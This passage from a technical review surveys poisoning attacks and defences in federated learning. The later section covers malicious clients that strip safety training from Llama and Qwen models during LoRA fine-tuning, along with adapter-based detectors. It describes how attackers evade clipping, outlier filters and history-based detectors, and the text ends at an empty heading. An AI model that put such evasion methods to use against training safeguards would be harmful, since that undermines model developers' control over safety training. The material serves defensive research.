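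The result requires that fewer than half the clients be malicious. It applies to smooth losses for which a small gradient guarantees that the loss is near its minimum, which includes some non-convex losses but not neural networks in general. The training speeds match less closely than the final errors, because one term in the upper bound on the number of rounds is larger than in the lower bound by a factor of L/μ, where L is the loss's maximum curvature. This factor can be large in practice.

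Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider honest clients with some poisoned examples. If an attacker can corrupt b of each client's m examples, this adds an error of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within a client. They conclude that corrupting 10% of clients completely is worse than corrupting 10% of every client's data, because clients in real systems differ so much. By their formula, this depends on ζ² being larger than σ², which may not hold because individual examples can also vary a lot.

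Neither theorem shows that data poisoning is as strong as an unconstrained attack against a particular server. Under plain averaging it is clearly weaker, since the attacker can't enlarge its updates at will, but clipping removes much of the unconstrained attacker's advantage. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compares the two experimentally on neural networks. Its data poisoner starts from a malicious gradient and constructs training examples that reproduce it as closely as possible. Data poisoning was less effective overall but covered the same range of severity, including attacks that made the model useless. This is far more damage than the drops of a few points that Pang and colleagues got from slightly altered images, so limiting how much the data may change probably matters more than requiring the attacker to use data.

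### Results from a large benchmark

Most of these comparisons involve one or two attacks, chosen by people who had designed one of them. *SoK*, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ran 15 attacks against plain averaging and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It tested clients with similar and dissimilar data, training for one or several steps per round. All clients took part in every round.

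Crude attacks did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, averaged over all the defences, random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3% and reversed gradients lowered it to 54.2%. Min-Max and Min-Sum, which limit their distance from honest updates, lowered it only to 65.7%, and LIE only to 70.1%. The Fang attack, which is designed to get past a particular rule, lowered it to 50.5%. The order was different on MNIST, where LIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum and reversed gradients all left accuracy between 57% and 61%, while random noise left it at 66.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding too many constraints to evade detection may weaken an attack. But averaging over defences makes crude attacks look stronger when many of the defences are weak, and a real attacker faces only one server.

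The pattern is sharper in the averages for individual defences. In the table, accuracy is the model's average accuracy under attacks meant to lower it, and success is the average share of inputs chosen by the attacker that the model got wrong in the intended way.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
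| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Clipping helped against attacks on general accuracy but made almost no difference to backdoors and other targeted attacks. On MNIST, Multi-Krum cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half but gave lower accuracy than plain averaging. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a data-only backdoor gets past clipping but not past Krum or Multi-Krum.

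The benchmark also reverses one of the field's oldest results. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, model replacement worked, but BadNets, a plain data poisoning attack that adds a pixel pattern to images, never exceeded the 10% success rate expected by chance. In the benchmark, BadNets had the highest average success rate of the targeted attacks, at 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Model replacement reached 58.4% and 57.3%, and reduced ordinary accuracy more.

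Zhang and colleagues credit BadNets' simplicity, because model replacement has several settings that need tuning for each dataset. It is probably just as important that the malicious clients participate in every round. An attacker who controls a sizeable share of the clients each round can let the backdoor build up without enlarging its updates, while one who appears only once must enlarge its update or the average will dilute it. BadNets' success rate rose as the share of malicious clients in the benchmark increased from 10% to 48%.

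### The dispute over attacker shares

Most of the alarming results depend on at least a few per cent of clients being malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who limited the share of malicious clients to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, concluded that simple measures such as clipping largely protect production systems. Their conclusion depends on real devices being expensive to take over and on operators keeping fake accounts out.

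The results in the clipping example depend heavily on these numbers. The next table uses the same limit of 1 and target distance of 5.

| Malicious share | Largest push per round | Rounds needed if nothing undoes it | Final distance if honest training undoes 0.2% per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 250 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 25 | 100 |

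The pushes are averages over rounds, since at the smallest shares of malicious clients, most rounds would include none. At a share of 0.01%, spreading the attack over many rounds hardly helps the attacker unless honest training undoes almost none of the damage, as may happen with a backdoor on rare inputs.

Mouri and colleagues accept part of Shejwalkar and colleagues' case. They say a successful attack typically needs about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. Keeping that many in contact would require a botnet, and its traffic could expose it. They also expect client verification to catch many fake clients. But they argue that malware could infect a large share of devices and let each one act alone, as in XFED. They describe a hypothetical campaign against a phone keyboard and cite real malware that spread quietly, including Triada and Joker on Android.

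Those cases show that attackers can compromise phones unnoticed, but not that anyone has taken over a fifth of the users of one federated system. XFED requires no communication but still needs a very large number of infected devices. Xie and colleagues use fake clients instead, so their attack depends on how well the operator verifies who takes part.

Facebook reported removing around six billion fake accounts in 2019, according to a 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues. This shows that fake accounts are easy to create, but also that a large platform can catch a great many of them. An attacker needs only ordinary accounts, and no access to the training software, to poison models that learn from likes, reviews and viewing habits. Shejwalkar and colleagues' tenfold higher limit for data poisoning reflects a similar judgement, but it could still be too low for a service with weak sign-up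 checks.

Attackers who want only a backdoor on rare inputs also need fewer clients. Wang and colleagues report success with 0.5% to 1% of clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report it with eight of 80,000 participants, exactly the 0.01% limit, although the server in that test used no defence.

When only a few organisations train a model together, even one attacker is a large share of the clients. If ten hospitals take part, for example, a single malicious hospital is 10% of the clients and participates in every round. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic in such systems because each organisation has its own security and monitoring. That is a good reason to doubt that someone could break into several hospitals at once, but a weaker reason to rule out a single dishonest member. The reassuring results at 0.01% come from settings with very many phones and don't carry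 over to this case.

### Which attack does better against which defence

| Server's defence | Attack that does better | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Unconstrained, especially with few malicious clients or few rounds | One enlarged update gave almost 100% backdoor success in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, where data poisoning failed. |
| Clipping | Neither gains from size; direction and the choice of target matter more | In PoisonedFL's ablations, enormous updates did as well as carefully sized ones. Wang and colleagues' rare-input backdoors survived clipping, while Sun and colleagues' more common ones did not. |
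| Outlier filtering | Constrained, if the attacker fits its updates to the filter | Projected backdoors passed Krum and Multi-Krum where data-only ones failed on CIFAR-10. Enormous updates did much worse than sized ones under Multi-Krum in PoisonedFL's ablations. |
| Trusted reference data | Unclear | FLTrust had the highest average accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but targeted attacks still had 46.3% success on CIFAR-10. The two studies of PoisonedFL disagree about whether it defeats FLTrust. |

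## Defences that remember past rounds

The robust rules described so far treat clients as interchangeable, so shuffling the clients' names in every round would not change the final model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an attacker can keep any such method away from the best model, however long training lasts. Their result also covers servers that remember earlier models or combined updates, as long as they don't track which client sent which update. It does not cover FLTrust, whose server has clean data of its own.

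### Why the server needs to know who sent what

For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ.

Here δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of an honest client's gradient, and μ is the curvature of the loss. More rounds don't reduce this error. The attacker needs only slightly more clients for longer training. About 32 are enough for 1,000 rounds and 60 for a million. The error is larger when the loss is flatter, because honest training then does less to reverse the attacker's pushes.

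The proof constructs two systems that send the server the same mix of updates. Here is a version with one parameter, x:

- In the all-honest system, each client's gradient is x − 5 in 4% of cases and x in the rest. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best value is x = 0.2.
- In the attacked system, honest clients' gradients are always x, so the best value is 0. Malicious clients make up 24% of the total. They send x − 5 just often enough for it to make up 4% of all updates.

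The attacker needs more than 4% of clients because the number of x − 5 gradients in the all-honest system varies by chance, and the attacker has to match it in every round. A server that ignores which client sent each gradient cannot tell the two systems apart, so its final value of x is off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

The difference is obvious when each update can be matched to the client that sent it. In the all-honest system, each client sends x − 5 about once every 25 rounds, so fewer than 2% of clients would go 100 rounds without sending it. In the attacked system, 76% of clients never send it.

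The server could instead reduce σ² by having clients compute each gradient on more examples. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, each client would need on the order of a million gradient computations instead of a thousand. Reusing gradients from earlier rounds takes much less computation.

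### Averaging each client's own gradients

Karimireddy and colleagues propose worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its own gradients:

new average = k × old average + (1 − k) × latest gradient.

The momentum factor k is typically 0.9 or 0.99. The server doesn't have to store a history for each client, because each client's average already contains it. Malicious clients can ignore the formula and send anything, but they now have to hide among honest updates that vary much less.

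An honest client's noise is independent from round to round, so averaging shrinks its standard deviation from σ to σ√((1 − k)/(1 + k)). Averaging does not shrink a constant bias.

| Momentum factor | Rounds averaged, roughly | Remaining honest noise | Bias of 0.2σ, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 8.9 |

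Momentum can change which update Krum selects. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.2σ, Krum picked a malicious update because it scored lower, at 61dσ² against 137dσ² for an honest one. With a momentum factor of 0.99, the malicious score is about 2.7dσ² and the honest one 0.8dσ², so Krum picks an honest update. A factor of 0.9 isn't enough, since the malicious update still scores lower, at 5.5dσ² against 8.0dσ².

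The attacker can respond by shifting less. To stay 0.2 standard deviations from the mean when the factor is 0.99, it has to cut its shift from 0.2σ to 0.014σ. The model then drifts about a fourteenth as far in the same number of rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule converges. Over T rounds with n clients, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

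√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)).

This falls to zero as T grows, which the lower bound rules out for methods that ignore which client sent each update. Malicious clients still slow training. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the bracket is 0.21, compared with 0.01 if none are, so reaching the same accuracy guarantee takes about 21 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

The proof also ties the momentum factor to the server's step size. Longer memory requires smaller steps, because old gradients come from old versions of the model and are useful only if the model has moved slowly since. In the one-parameter model with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.01, the proof's formula gives a factor of 0.92.

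The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Averaging reduces noise that changes from round to round, but not lasting differences between clients. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3σ, the spread among honest clients is about 0.31σ even with a momentum factor of 0.99, so a bias of 0.2σ is only 0.65 standard deviations. Worker momentum therefore helps least when clients' data is most uneven, which is also when the memoryless rules are weakest.

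### Clipping around the previous update

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced alongside worker momentum, limits how far each client's update can be from the previous round's combined update, whereas norm clipping limits its distance from zero. The server subtracts the previous combined update from each client's update, shortens the difference to length τ if it is longer, then averages the differences and adds the average to the previous combined update. If f of n clients are malicious, they can shift the result by at most fτ/n from the previous combined update. With worker momentum, the combined update changes slowly, so a small τ can still leave most honest updates intact.

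One reason for proposing a new rule was that several older ones fail even without an attacker. In one test, each class of handwritten digits had half as many examples as the one before, and clients computed gradients on single examples. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common classes and stopped at 75% accuracy, because gradients from the other classes were so rare that these rules ignored them. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

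The main tests trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five were malicious in most runs, and 11 in the runs with inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, LIE substantially lowered accuracy under every robust rule, including centred clipping, which stores the last combined update but doesn't distinguish between clients. Adding momentum generally improved all the rules. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case and nearly matched the accuracy of a run with no attacker.

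The formal guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, half the smallest share in these experiments. It also contains a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce, so it gives little indication of how well the rule should work in practice.

### Exploiting the reference point

An attacker can easily find the reference point. The server moves the model by the combined update multiplied by the learning rate, so anyone who knows that rate can recover the update from two successive global models. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) used this to build an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation.

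Older attacks start from the current honest mean and shift it. Suppose the honest mean lies 3 units from the reference point and the attacker adds a shift of 1 at a right angle. The total distance is √10, or about 3.2. If the server clips that distance to 1, the harmful part shrinks to about 0.3, and most of what remains points towards the honest mean. The new attack starts from the reference point and adds a shift of length 1, so clipping to 1 doesn't shrink it. A tighter radius would shrink it, but everything left would still be harmful.

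The attacker chooses a direction by taking a vector of ones, with one entry per parameter, and removing the part that lies along a target point. In the main experiments, this target is 90% the previous combined update and 10% the current honest mean. The resulting shift is at a right angle to the target. The vector of ones is fixed and the target changes little between rounds, so the shift also changes little. In a model with many parameters, removing one direction from the vector of ones probably changes it very little, so the attack would push nearly all parameters the same way in every round, much like PoisonedFL with a sign vector of all +1s.

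Checking the angle of an update doesn't expose this attack. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and a clipping radius of 0.1, malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference point, compared with 0.2 for the honest mean. A filter that removed the updates least aligned with the reference point would remove honest clients first.

Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave the attacker full knowledge of honest updates. When every client had similar data and training used centred clipping and a momentum factor of 0.99, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on FashionMNIST, nearly 35 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The older attacks did not stop training when the server used centred clipping with a radius of 1. These results don't contradict the convergence theorem, because 20% of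 clients were malicious and the server used ordinary step sizes instead of the shrinking ones in the proof.

They also questioned the claim that centred clipping works well over a very wide range of radii. Training tended to diverge with a radius of 10 or more. With a radius of 0.1, momentum and dissimilar data, training failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even without an attacker.

The same paper contains some of the most direct evidence that LIE works by accumulation. LIE isn't designed to keep a fixed direction, but its successive shifts on CIFAR-10 had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 because they follow the spread of honest updates, which changes slowly. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the shift in every other round, leaving its size unchanged, the model trained normally under the trimmed mean. Worker momentum, used as a defence, makes the attacker's shifts smaller but also more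 consistent, raising the similarity to 0.995 with a factor of 0.9 and 0.999 with 0.99.

Their remedy, sequential centred clipping, makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their updates match the reference and divides them into clusters. It then forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster. For each group in turn, it averages the updates, clips that average around the current reference point, and uses the result as the reference for the next group. Malicious clients that send similar updates should end up in the same cluster and therefore in different groups. With a momentum factor of 0.9, CIFAR-10 accuracy was close to normal under all the attacks tested. However, LIE's updates can fall into several clusters, which would put more than one malicious client in a group.

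### When different clients are malicious at different times

In the example with x − 5 gradients, records of past rounds would no longer help if all clients took turns sending the malicious gradient, because each would send it about once in 25 rounds in both systems. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound applies to every algorithm if the set of malicious clients can change every round. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops attackers from adopting new names but not from taking over different devices.

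Dorfman and colleagues studied how many times the set of malicious clients can change before a defence fails, and found that worker momentum can fail after surprisingly few changes. In their counterexample, one of three clients is malicious at any time. With a momentum factor of 0.99, each client's malicious turn lasts about 33 rounds, during which it keeps its running average offset by a vector v, which can be as large as the attacker likes. Its honest gradients then reduce the offset by 1% per round, so about half is left when its next turn begins 67 rounds later. From the second cycle onwards, all three averages are therefore always offset by between roughly 0.5v and v, so there is no undamaged average for a robust rule to follow.

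If the server sets the momentum factor as the theory recommends, the attack needs to change which client is malicious about 3√T times over T rounds, or about 300 times in 10,000 rounds. A simulation with two parameters and 3,000 rounds agreed with the analysis. When the malicious client kept changing, the error levelled off at a value that grew with the attack's strength, whereas a stronger attack did not clearly increase the final error when the same client was malicious throughout.

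The counterexample is somewhat fragile, because the attacker has to restore half of the offset at the start of each turn. With a factor of 0.99, this takes a single gradient of about 49v, which a server can work out from the sudden change if it stores the previous average. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether a filter could make worker momentum an effective defence.

The attacker must also control most of the clients at one time or another. An attacker who could permanently control two of three clients would defeat any rule that follows the majority, so rotation would give it no new power. Rotation is a threat when the number of clients that can be malicious at once is limited, but the number that can be malicious over time is not. For example, operators might keep removing malware from some devices while it spreads to others.

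Their own method, DynaBRO, does without memory of earlier rounds. In each round, the server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each client computes 2^J gradients at the current model. The server then applies a robust rule three times: to single gradients, to averages of 2^(J−1) gradients and to averages of 2^J. Calling the results A, B and C, it updates the model with

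A + 2^J × (C − B).

Multiplying by 2^J compensates for the rarity of large J. On average, the terms for successive values of J cancel, leaving the result for the largest batch. With a limit of 1,000 gradients per round, the expected update matches what the server would get from batches of 512, but each client computes only about ten gradients per round on average. The bias is small because large batches have little noise to conceal an attack.

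A client that turned malicious partway through a large batch could do a lot of harm, because the server multiplies the difference by 2^J. A filter therefore discards the correction when B and C differ by more than noise from honest clients could cause. Dorfman and colleagues prove that, with this filter, such changes can happen in about √T rounds without slowing the convergence rate by more than logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that all clients have the same data and that the noise has a fixed maximum size.

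In MNIST tests of worker momentum and DynaBRO, eight of 17 clients were malicious, and the experimenters picked a new malicious set at regular intervals. Worker momentum with a factor of 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, but with a factor of 0.9 it still worked when the set changed every 20. This is consistent with the larger factor averaging over more past rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even when the set changed every five rounds. On CIFAR-10, momentum was slightly better when few clients were malicious at once, and DynaBRO was much better when malicious clients sometimes outnumbered honest ones. These comparisons gave both methods the same total number of gradients and left out DynaBRO's filter.

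### Keeping a record of each client

The server can also store a history for each client and use it to decide whom to exclude. The safeguard in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, keeps a running total for every client and removes those whose totals lie too far from a typical one. A small but persistent bias therefore becomes easier to detect as rounds pass. Over 316 rounds, a bias of 0.2σ adds up to 63σ, while an honest client's noise adds up to about 18σ, so the malicious total stands out by 3.6 standard deviations. The few sign reversals that PoisonedFL used to escape detection would barely alter this total.

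The safeguard needs a limit on how many past rounds it uses. For 10,000 rounds of training, its theory uses windows on the order of 316 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues object that removing clients permanently is risky and that resetting the list after each window makes the method sensitive to the window's length. Dorfman and colleagues add that the safeguard can handle changes in which clients are malicious between windows, but not within one. Their own method, DynaBRO, also compares each client with a typical one, in an optional rule that averages only the updates close to a median. Uneven data is a problem here too, because an honest client with unusual data builds up an unusual total.

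FLDetector assumes that attackers' updates are hard to predict from their past behaviour. It predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This works against attackers who change direction often, but not against PoisonedFL, whose updates are easy to predict because they keep the same direction.

FLANDERS, a 2023 detector, treats the updates as a time series and looks for sudden departures from recent history (Behfar and Mortier, 2026, *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*). Its creators designed it for extreme attacks. FLANDERS would probably miss a small manipulation that began in the first round, because the manipulation would already be part of the history it compares against.

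A malicious client can also behave well for a while to build up trust. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider malicious clients that decide independently in each round whether to poison, so anywhere from none to all of them may attack in a given round. A defence that always splits updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one will then discard honest updates when nobody attacks, and keep the malicious cluster when attackers are in the majority.

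EnCAgg judges each round separately, so a client's good behaviour in earlier rounds doesn't make the server trust it more. Instead, the server must know at least two clients that are honest. It projects all the gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most, then groups those that lie close together. The distance between the known honest clients' gradients determines what counts as close. This grouping can leave out honest clients with unusual data. To include them, a small generative model creates artificial gradients near the edge of the honest group, and the server repeats the grouping with these added. The artificial gradients can link unusual honest gradients to the group. The server then excludes the artificial gradients from the final average.

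Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy with their defence than with the others they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a collection of news-reading data, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high. In their threat model, attackers switch between honest and malicious updates over multiple rounds, but they do not have to follow a fixed direction like PoisonedFL's. The method is most plausible for a group of organisations in which the server's operator runs two of the clients. Knowing that some clients are honest is a substantial advantage in itself, because the server could train safely, though more slowly, on their gradients alone.

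### When clients rarely take part

Records are only useful if clients come back often enough to fill them. Behfar and Mortier work out how many observations the server needs to detect a constant bias of size b in one client's updates. For a standard two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the number is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/b².

A bias of 0.2σ therefore takes about 196 observations. If the client takes part in 10% of rounds, collecting them takes some 1,960 rounds.

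| Size of bias | Observations needed | Rounds at 10% participation | Rounds at 1% participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 8 | 78 | 780 |
| 0.5σ | 31 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 0.2σ | 196 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| 0.1σ | 785 | 7,850 | 78,500 |

These figures are for one client. With 1,000 honest clients, a 5% false alarm rate would flag 50 of them. Limiting the chance of any false alarm among them to 5% would raise the number of observations needed from 196 to about 600.

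However, the formula measures bias along a single direction, which the server must already know. Shifting each of a million parameters by 0.2σ produces a total shift of 200σ along the attacker's direction. If noise is independent across parameters, a server that knew this direction could detect the shift from a single update. For attacks spread across the whole model, finding the direction may therefore be harder than collecting enough observations.

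In a system with ten million phones and 1,000 participants per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so collecting a record of 196 updates from one phone would take nearly two million rounds. Worker momentum has the same problem, because a phone's running average would consist of gradients from long-outdated models. Methods that follow individual clients therefore suit a few dozen organisations that take part in every round much better than they suit phones. An attacker who can easily create accounts can also abandon each one before its record looks suspicious.

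### Comparing several models

Behfar and Mortier propose a defence that doesn't need clients to return. The server trains several copies of the model, each on its own random sample of clients, and regularly compares their parameters and their losses on a few test prompts. Random sampling gives some copies more malicious clients than others, so poisoning should make the copies diverge. The server can then isolate the clients that trained an unusual copy or go back to an earlier version.

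For two copies that start a round identical, they derive the expected squared distance between them at the end of the round. With n clients per copy, it is proportional to

(1/n) × (p(1 − p)‖b‖² + pV_m + (1 − p)V_h),

where p is the malicious share, b the bias, and V_m and V_h the total variances of malicious and honest updates. The first term is the signal that the defence looks for.

Behfar and Mortier point out that attackers can offset this signal by sending updates with little variance. For an attack like LIE, the effect is larger than their remark suggests. If 20% of clients are malicious and all send the honest mean shifted by 0.2σ in every parameter, the bias term adds only 0.6% to the squared distance, while the missing noise removes 20%, so the poisoned copies end up closer together than clean ones would. If the malicious updates were as noisy as honest ones, the squared distance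 would increase by 0.6%, which the server could easily mistake for chance variation.

The experiments used 100 simulated clients on one workstation, a small language model and about 20 rounds. Clients trained on short sentence openings such as "Once upon a time", and malicious ones added one of three trigger phrases. The measure was AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random attacked case a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Against backdoors, the method with three copies scored about 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the round and how often clients were available. The FLANDERS baseline settled near 0.55, but it was a simplified version that compressed each update to 128 numbers, so this is weak evidence about the original.

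Slow drift, in which malicious clients add a small constant bias every round, was the hardest attack to detect, with an AUC typically between 0.3 and 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked cases tended to look more normal than clean ones, possibly because malicious updates were less noisy than honest ones. In a second set of tests, with 5% of clients malicious, copies differed greatly under slow drift, but only in some of the three runs. Twenty rounds are also very few for studying an attack that depends on accumulation.

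### Making the model less sensitive to drift

A server that can't prevent all drift may still be able to limit how much the drift changes the model's predictions. In *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) have honest clients train the model so that parameter changes affect its predictions less. The stronger of their two versions adds a penalty to each client's loss, proportional to the squared size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. Computing the Jacobian exactly would need a separate pass through the network for every class, but a random combination of the classes gives a good enough estimate in one extra pass.

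The penalty targets the step from drift to wrong predictions, so it needs no record of past rounds and works with any aggregation rule. It lowers L_f, the constant in the earlier margin argument that limits how far a logit can move for a given drift. If L_f halves and the margins stay the same, the attacker has to move the model at least twice as far to be sure of reaching the same limit.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients, up to 20% of them malicious, using LIE and the Fang attack. Training lasted 600 rounds for most of the CIFAR-10 tests. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, when clients held similar data:

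| Rule | Gain under LIE | Gain under the Fang attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| Median | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Bulyan | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| FLTrust | 2.1 | 0.4 |

They attribute the smaller gains against the Fang attack to its deliberate choice of direction, and describe LIE's shifts as irregular. That explanation is doubtful, since Özfatura and colleagues found LIE's shifts almost the same from one round to the next. A more likely reason is that LIE doesn't target the directions to which the model is most sensitive, so lowering the overall sensitivity weakens it more. If so, the penalty should also help against PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in a random direction, although it moves the model much further.

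The Jacobian shrank by up to 99.93%, a far larger change than any of the gains in accuracy, possibly because a model can reduce its Jacobian by making all its logits smaller. This shrinks the margins too and leaves predictions almost as easy to flip. The penalty also had no effect when the attack had already stopped the model from learning, because there was no working model left to stabilise.

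## Accumulation in the fine-tuning of language models

Most of the experiments described so far trained small image classifiers, but language models are also trained in rounds. Developers repeatedly fine-tune a pretrained model on new conversations, and several organisations can fine-tune one model together through federated learning. Poisoning tests in these settings mostly vary the share of malicious clients and keep the number of poisoned rounds fixed, so they provide less evidence about accumulation than their titles suggest.

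### What an update looks like with adapters

Sending billions of parameters back and forth in every round would be slow, so federated fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The pretrained weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, each client trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model uses

W = W₀ + BA.

The pair is called an adapter, and its rank r is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with 3.41 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.04% of the model's total.

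A server can inspect such a small update more easily. But adapters also alter how malicious changes accumulate, because the model uses the product BA. Suppose A and B are single numbers, with A starting at 1 and B at 0, and an attacker raises both by 0.01 per round. After T rounds the product is 0.01T + 0.0001T². The second term overtakes the first after 100 rounds, so the effect of steadily changing both matrices can grow faster than the number of rounds. None of the experiments below tests whether this matters in practice.

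### Losing safety training to a fifth of the clients

Tao and colleagues simulated ten clients with 500 examples each and drew three clients per round for 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations. Malicious clients ran the same software on harmful material, which makes this a data poisoning attack. Tao and colleagues then used another language model to measure how often the fine-tuned model responded safely to harmful requests. The table gives these scores for one combination of datasets. The middle column shows the scores for the strongest version of their proposed defence.

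| Malicious clients | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Llama 3.1 8B, defended | Qwen2.5 7B, no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75.8% | – | 96.2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 77.1% | 44.2% |
| 40% | 7.3% | 75.0% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 75.4% | 24.4% |

With other datasets, making 20% of clients malicious lowered Qwen's safety score to as low as 32.3%. The general quality of the answers hardly changed, so an operator who tracked only quality would have missed the loss of safety. On a ten-point quality test, Qwen scored 5.14 without malicious clients and 5.06 with 20%, and Llama's score rose slightly.

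With two malicious clients among ten, about 53% of rounds include at least one of them, and the model receives about 60 malicious updates out of 300. The scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether safety collapsed in the first ten rounds or declined throughout. The experiment therefore tests how the share of malicious clients affects safety, but not whether the damage accumulates over rounds.

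Seven older defences did little to protect Llama when 30% of clients were malicious. Its score ranged from 11.4% under the trimmed mean to 20.6% under Multi-Krum. However, the defences were at a disadvantage because the server received only three updates per round. Krum needs at least five to tolerate one malicious client, and malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about 18% of rounds. Multi-Krum still raised Qwen's score from 44.2% to 59.0%.

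### Recognising malicious adapters

Training on harmful data changes an adapter in a recognisable direction. Tao and colleagues take the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, rescale them to length one, and pass them to a linear classifier they have already trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates.

The classifier becomes less precise over the rounds because the global model changes and new updates no longer resemble the early examples. Two versions of the defence therefore score each client during the first 20 rounds and then freeze the scores. A client that behaved well for those 20 rounds could poison the remaining 80 without lowering its score.

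In the strongest version, each client also trains a second "shadow" adapter that never enters the global model. Its updates drift much less, and in tests on Llama the classifier caught more than 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the honest ones. But the clients run the shadow training themselves, so a model poisoning attacker could train the shadow on clean data and the real adapter on harmful data. Tao and colleagues did not test this. They also found that the classifier may not carry over to a different model, and it requires all clients to start from the same random adapter.

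A fixed classifier could also miss new kinds of harmful data. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, retrain it whenever clients move on to a new task, and restrict the changes so that it still recognises earlier kinds. Their server also records the usual size and direction of updates to each part of the adapter. It multiplies a client's contribution to that part by

exp(−λ(1 − s)D),

where s is the client's safety score, D measures how far the update departs from the record, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A client with a perfect score of 1 keeps its full weight however unusual its update is. This protects honest clients with unusual data, but it also means that the record cannot catch an attacker whom the classifier has missed. Retraining the classifier requires labelled malicious updates for every new task, so the defender has to anticipate what the poisoned data will look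 like.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not need labelled attacks. The server examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale a model's internal signals and hold a small share of its parameters. It stores each client's latest change to these parameters and uses the median of these changes across all clients as a reference. If the clients in a round fall into two groups, the server keeps the group closer to the reference. Because it stores only the latest change, it does not add up a small bias from the same client over many rounds.

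Li and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients over 200 rounds, with 20 clients taking part in each round. Malicious clients trained on randomly chosen target words. When 40% of clients were malicious, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 2.8% with the defence, 15% under FLAME and 28% under plain averaging. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. It was above 1,200 even without an attack, so the model, which the clients trained from scratch, had learned little.

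These tests also vary only the malicious share. Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide damage that built up later. They also exclude attackers who imitate normal changes to the normalisation layers. The method would need to be modified for ordinary adapter training, because clients that freeze the normalisation layers produce no changes for the server to compare.

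### Imitating honest adapters

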